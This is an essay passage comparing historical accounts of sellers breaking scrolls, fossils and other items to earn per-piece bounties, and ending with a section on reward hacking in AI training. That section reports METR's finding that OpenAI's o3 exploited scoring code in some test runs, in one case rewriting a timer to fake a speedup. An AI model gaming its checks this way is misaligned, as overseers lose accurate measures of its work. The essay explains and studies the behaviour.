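People very likely broke some manuscripts after finding them. The fresh cuts Barthélemy reported are good evidence for this, and it would have been hard to dig up and carry the manuscripts without breaking some. We don't know how much they broke, but the excavated fragments suggest that it was a small part of the total damage, since the scrolls in Cave 4 were already in pieces when the first Bedouin climbed in.

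The evidence that finders tore scrolls because they were paid by the piece is weak. It consists of a story from an unnamed source, one eyewitness who thought it was true, and a colleague who arrived later and seems to have accepted it. Nobody identifies a torn scroll, a seller who tore one, or a price per piece. A few sellers could easily have done this in 1950 or 1951, when the buyers were still working out how to pay, but it is almost certainly not why the Dead Sea Scrolls are in fragments.

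The fragments themselves may still hold better evidence. If sellers tore pieces to earn more, some fragments should fit together along clean modern edges, and both halves should have reached the museum from the same seller at about the same time. Such pairs should be common among the earliest purchases and rare after the area rate was introduced. But matching fragments to sales is difficult, because the museum's ledger describes each purchase only briefly and the scholars sorted the Cave 4 purchases by manuscript. Institutions that gave money were therefore promised a share of the sorted fragments, not the particular ones their money had bought.

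## Is the fossil-fragment story better documented, and what do such stories show about AI?

The fossil story is better documented, mainly because the man who set the price complained in print about what the sellers did. In the 1930s, the palaeontologist Ralph von Koenigswald collected fossils around Sangiran, a village in Central Java, and bought many of them from local people. *Java Man and the Politics of Natural History* (Drieënhuizen and Sysling, 2021) cites his book *Meeting Prehistoric Man* (1956) for the details. He paid half a cent or one cent for an ordinary tooth and ten cents for a fragment of skull. On page 97 of his book, he complained that his "commercial brown friends" were breaking large fossils into pieces because he paid them for every piece they brought him.

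Nobody has found an equivalent account for the scrolls. Von Koenigswald gives the fee per piece and says that the sellers broke fossils and why. He was writing almost twenty years later, but about his own purchases, whereas Barthélemy only agreed with a story that his interviewer had heard.

### A buyer with little money

Von Koenigswald was looking for remains of *Pithecanthropus*, the early human now called *Homo erectus*. The Dutch anatomist Eugène Dubois had found the first specimen, known as Java Man, elsewhere on Java in 1891 and 1892. Adi (2013), writing in The Jakarta Post, credits von Koenigswald with discovering the Sangiran fossils in 1934. But naturalists had reported mammal remains from there in 1864, and villagers in Central Java already knew about the bones in their rice fields. According to Drieënhuizen and Sysling, the villagers thought the bones came from giants and used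 them as talismans and medicine. The sellers therefore knew where to look and had their own uses for the fossils.

The low prices partly reflect von Koenigswald's finances. He lost his post at the Dutch colonial Geological Survey in 1934, when it ran short of money, and carried on with grants. When the money ran out, his collector Atma cooked for him and did his laundry.

A skull fragment was worth ten to twenty times as much as a tooth, so it was the obvious thing to break. At ten cents each, thirty fragments would have brought in three guilders, the price of at least three hundred teeth. We don't know what he would have paid for a complete skull, but the finder could surely have asked for more than ten cents. The incentive to break fossils was clearest for someone with a large skull fragment, who could expect ten cents for it intact and twenty for two pieces.

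### Thirty fragments of one skull

The complaint also fits Christine Hertler's account of a broken skull in the biography *Von Koenigswald, Gustav Heinrich Ralph*. The partial skull was found at Sangiran in August 1937, and von Koenigswald announced it that December with a photographic plate of its thirty fragments. Hertler writes that the collectors had damaged it while collecting it, and that the breaks were fresh.

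Hertler gives no motive and doesn't mention payment by the piece. The collectors could have broken the skull by accident, since old bone is brittle, and fresh breaks look the same whether or not they were deliberate. Hertler may also have learned about the damage from von Koenigswald's writings, in which case the two accounts are not independent. The plate is better evidence because von Koenigswald published it within months, when he had no anecdote to illustrate, but it can only show that the skull was in pieces.

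Still, the pieces are what one would expect if collectors broke bones for money, since von Koenigswald ended up with many fragments that fitted together along fresh edges. Barthélemy had fragments with fresh edges, but not the neighbouring fragments.

A later find at Sangiran is closer to what happened to Barthélemy. Franz Weidenreich, the anatomist in charge of the Peking Man excavations, visited in September 1938, and that winter von Koenigswald took an upper jaw from Sangiran to Weidenreich's laboratory in Beijing. The two men noticed fresh breaks at the back of the jaw, so von Koenigswald sent his collectors to look for more. A few weeks later a parcel arrived with seven large fragments of an almost complete skull, though none of them joined the jaw. If he was still paying ten cents a piece, the collectors could easily have earned more by breaking up the large fragments, but they didn't.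 He may have changed his terms, or the collectors may have broken fewer fossils on purpose than he thought.

Dubois, who had fallen out with von Koenigswald, unintentionally gave a good description of the harm done by the breakage. In 1938 he argued that reconstructing the skull from thirty pieces had altered its shape. In a follow-up that year, *Explanatory statement concerning the Communication of Eug. Dubois*, he said he did not mean that von Koenigswald had done this on purpose. He explained that tiny errors are inevitable when someone joins two fragments, and that each error tilts the far edge of the piece, where the next fragment has to go. Thirty fragments need at least 29 joins. If five joins in a row were each off by one degree in the same direction, the last piece would be five degrees out, and Dubois thought the errors could multiply rather than add up. He said that after fifty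 years of such work, he could not have restored the skull's original form.

Hertler disagrees and says a fossil with fresh breaks is quite easy to put back together. Dubois was hardly neutral, since he rejected von Koenigswald's view of what *Pithecanthropus* was. Other researchers accepted the skull as a second specimen. But even if this reconstruction was good, the collectors had broken a bone whose shape anyone could have measured, which left room for two experts to argue about that shape.

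The fossil story also has some support from Teuku Jacob, an Indonesian palaeontologist who worked at Sangiran after independence. According to Drieënhuizen and Sysling, he reported the same problem in 1973. He wrote that prices there were much higher than at other sites, and that local people didn't always reveal exactly where they had found a fossil, for fear of losing a source of income. Concealing the location does a different kind of damage, because dating a fossil depends on knowing which layer it came from.

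### Burned skulls and Chinese dinosaurs

In some versions of the fossil story, after von Koenigswald found out and cancelled the payments, the villagers retaliated by burning the skulls they still had. People who repeat this cite *Java Man*, a 2001 book by the geologists Swisher and Curtis and the popular science writer Lewin. The book was published more than sixty years after the events, and no earlier source for the burning has turned up.

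The burning is also hard to fit with the other evidence. Von Koenigswald's collectors kept bringing him human fossils from Sangiran after 1937, and he was still getting important ones there in April 1941. Between 1937 and 1941 he got only three fragmentary skulls, five pieces of jaw and a number of teeth, so it seems unlikely that villagers had spare skulls to burn. They might have burned some animal bones after a quarrel over money, and the story might have grown from there. But the burning isn't needed to explain anything, so a careful writer would leave it out.

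The Chinese version, in which farmers smash dinosaur bones for a reward, is even less well documented. Dobelli gives no place, buyer, price or source. His story may be the Java one with the country and the animal changed. The two could have been confused because von Koenigswald also bought fossils from Chinese pharmacists in Batavia (now Jakarta), who sold them as medicine, and took his best Sangiran finds to Beijing. But this is a guess, and someone in China may really have paid for dinosaur bones by the piece.

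### Rats in Hanoi, cobras in Delhi

Two other famous bounty stories show how much the evidence for such anecdotes can vary. In 1902 the French colonial government in Hanoi offered one cent for each dead rat and accepted the tail as proof. Officials then noticed live rats without tails, because catchers were cutting off the tails and releasing the rats to breed. The historian Michael Vann told the story from colonial archives in *Of Rats, Rice, and Race* (2003). His evidence is better than any for the scrolls, because the administration recorded the scheme at the time and live rats without tails are hard to explain any other way.

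The cobra story gave the "cobra effect" its name, in a 2001 book by the German economist Horst Siebert. The British authorities in Delhi supposedly paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras and then released them when the payments stopped. In 2025 the Friends of Snakes Society, an Indian conservation group, published an investigation called *The Cobra Effect*. The group found no record from the period that anyone bred cobras or was prosecuted for it. The earliest source it could find was an 1873 newspaper article that introduced the claim with the words "it was alleged".

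The lack of records alone doesn't disprove the story, since anyone breeding cobras to cheat the government would have had reason to hide it. But the Bombay Natural History Society investigated the rumour in 1887 and concluded that breeding cobras in captivity was "highly improbable". The Friends of Snakes Society also found that Madras had cut its bounty in 1873 because of cost, not fraud. The group openly dislikes the story and regards it as a colonial slander, but the 1887 inquiry is serious evidence against it.

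| Story | Recorded price per item | Who reports the cheating | Physical trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrolls, about 1950 | None found | An unnamed source; one buyer agreed about fifty years later | Fresh cuts, but the adjoining pieces were missing |
| Java fossils, 1930s | Ten cents per skull fragment | The buyer, about twenty years later; Jacob reported the same problem in 1973 | A skull in thirty pieces, with fresh breaks |
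| Hanoi rats, 1902 | One cent per tail | Colonial officials at the time | Live rats without tails |
| Delhi cobras, 1800s | None found for Delhi | A newspaper reporting an allegation | None |

The scroll story is better documented than the cobra story but less well documented than the fossil story. Unlike the cobra story, it has a witness who was in the right place. But it has no recorded price, and the buyer didn't complain about the practice when he described his own purchases.

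### Who tells these stories

In all four stories, the people accused of cheating were poorer than the people who paid them, and nearly all the testimony comes from the payers or others on their side. Three of the stories take place under colonial rule. In the fourth, the West Bank was under Jordanian rule when the museum bought its scrolls, but British and French men set the terms.

The payers' language is often contemptuous. Von Koenigswald wrote of his "commercial brown friends", and Fields's "wily nomads", written in 2009, is not much better. Dubois called his workers "indolent as frogs in winter" during the fasting month and complained that they hid finds from him. Many of them were forced labourers, as Drieënhuizen and Sysling point out, so they had no obvious reason to help him. Drieënhuizen and Sysling see in such passages a colonial superior who watches the people under him with no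 concern for their situation.

This doesn't make the stories false. The buyer is often best placed to notice that something odd is happening to what he buys. Von Koenigswald was also admitting his own mistake, which people seldom invent, even if he worded it in a way that blamed the sellers. And Jacob, an Indonesian scientist with no colonial rule to defend, reported the same behaviour.

But it should make us slower to accept a story that has no other evidence. A buyer who already thinks the sellers are cunning will probably see a fresh break as a trick, when a careless blow with a hoe might have caused it. Nobody seems to have asked the collectors at Sangiran how the skull broke. People who hear such a story later may also find it convincing because the characters are familiar, and so never ask for a source. By the early twentieth century, Mark Twain could joke that the best way to get more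 snakes in India was to pay a bounty on them, and expect readers to agree.

The behaviour has little to do with being poor or colonised. When the United States Congress paid railway builders by the mile in the 1860s, Thomas Durant of the Union Pacific added a needless bend to the line. People who broke a fossil bone to earn an extra ten cents were responding in the same way to the same kind of rule, though they needed the money much more.

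### From finders to training

One part of the fossil story applies directly to AI. Splitting things into pieces raises a reward based on the number of pieces, whether a villager or a computer program does it.

The behaviour can come about in very different ways. Von Koenigswald's sellers had their own aims, and they could work out what the price implied and act on it the same day. They could also refuse to sell, hide where a fossil came from, or hold out for more. The scroll dealers did all of this too, and their buyers responded by changing their terms.

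In reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI systems, a program makes many attempts at a task and receives a score for each. The training procedure then adjusts the program so that whatever it did in the high-scoring attempts becomes more likely. Suppose a program hands in a fossil either whole, for a score of 1, or in *n* pieces, for a score of *n*, and that it splits the fossil with probability *q*. Its average score is 1 + *q*(*n* − 1), which rises with *q*. In the simplest form of this training, the average push towards splitting in each round is proportional to

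*q*(1 − *q*)(*n* − 1).

With six pieces and a program that splits one time in a hundred, the push is about 0.05. Once the program splits half the time, the push is 1.25, about twenty-five times as strong. Training can therefore turn a rare accident into regular behavior without the program needing to want anything or understand what a fossil is. If *q* is zero, the push is also zero, because training can't reward something that never happens. A seller doesn't need such an accident, because he can work out the trick before he breaks any bones.

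The contrast is less sharp for today's language models, which can read a description of how software will score them and reason about it. They don't necessarily find tricks by chance. But we can't tell from a story about fossils whether they have anything like the sellers' intentions.

Researchers can measure specification gaming in AI systems directly, so the case for taking it seriously does not depend on such stories. In June 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. METR had given o3, then one of OpenAI's newest models, programming and research tasks that software scored automatically. It looked for runs in which the model had tried to get its score by exploiting the scoring code or the set-up instead of doing the task. It found this in 39 of 128 runs (about 30 percent) on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and in 8 of 1,087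 runs (0.7 percent) on HCAST, a broader set of mostly software tasks. In one case the model was supposed to make a program faster, but instead rewrote the timer so that it always showed a fast result.

METR had a record of what o3 did in each run, so the evidence doesn't depend on a buyer's memory. The tests don't show how o3 came to behave this way, because METR tested the finished model and didn't observe its training. They also involve tampering with a score, which is closer to forging a scroll than to tearing one into pieces.

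METR suggested that the gap between the two sets of tasks was large because the model could read the entire scoring function on many of the RE-Bench tasks. Von Koenigswald's sellers similarly knew exactly what he would pay for, because he had told them.
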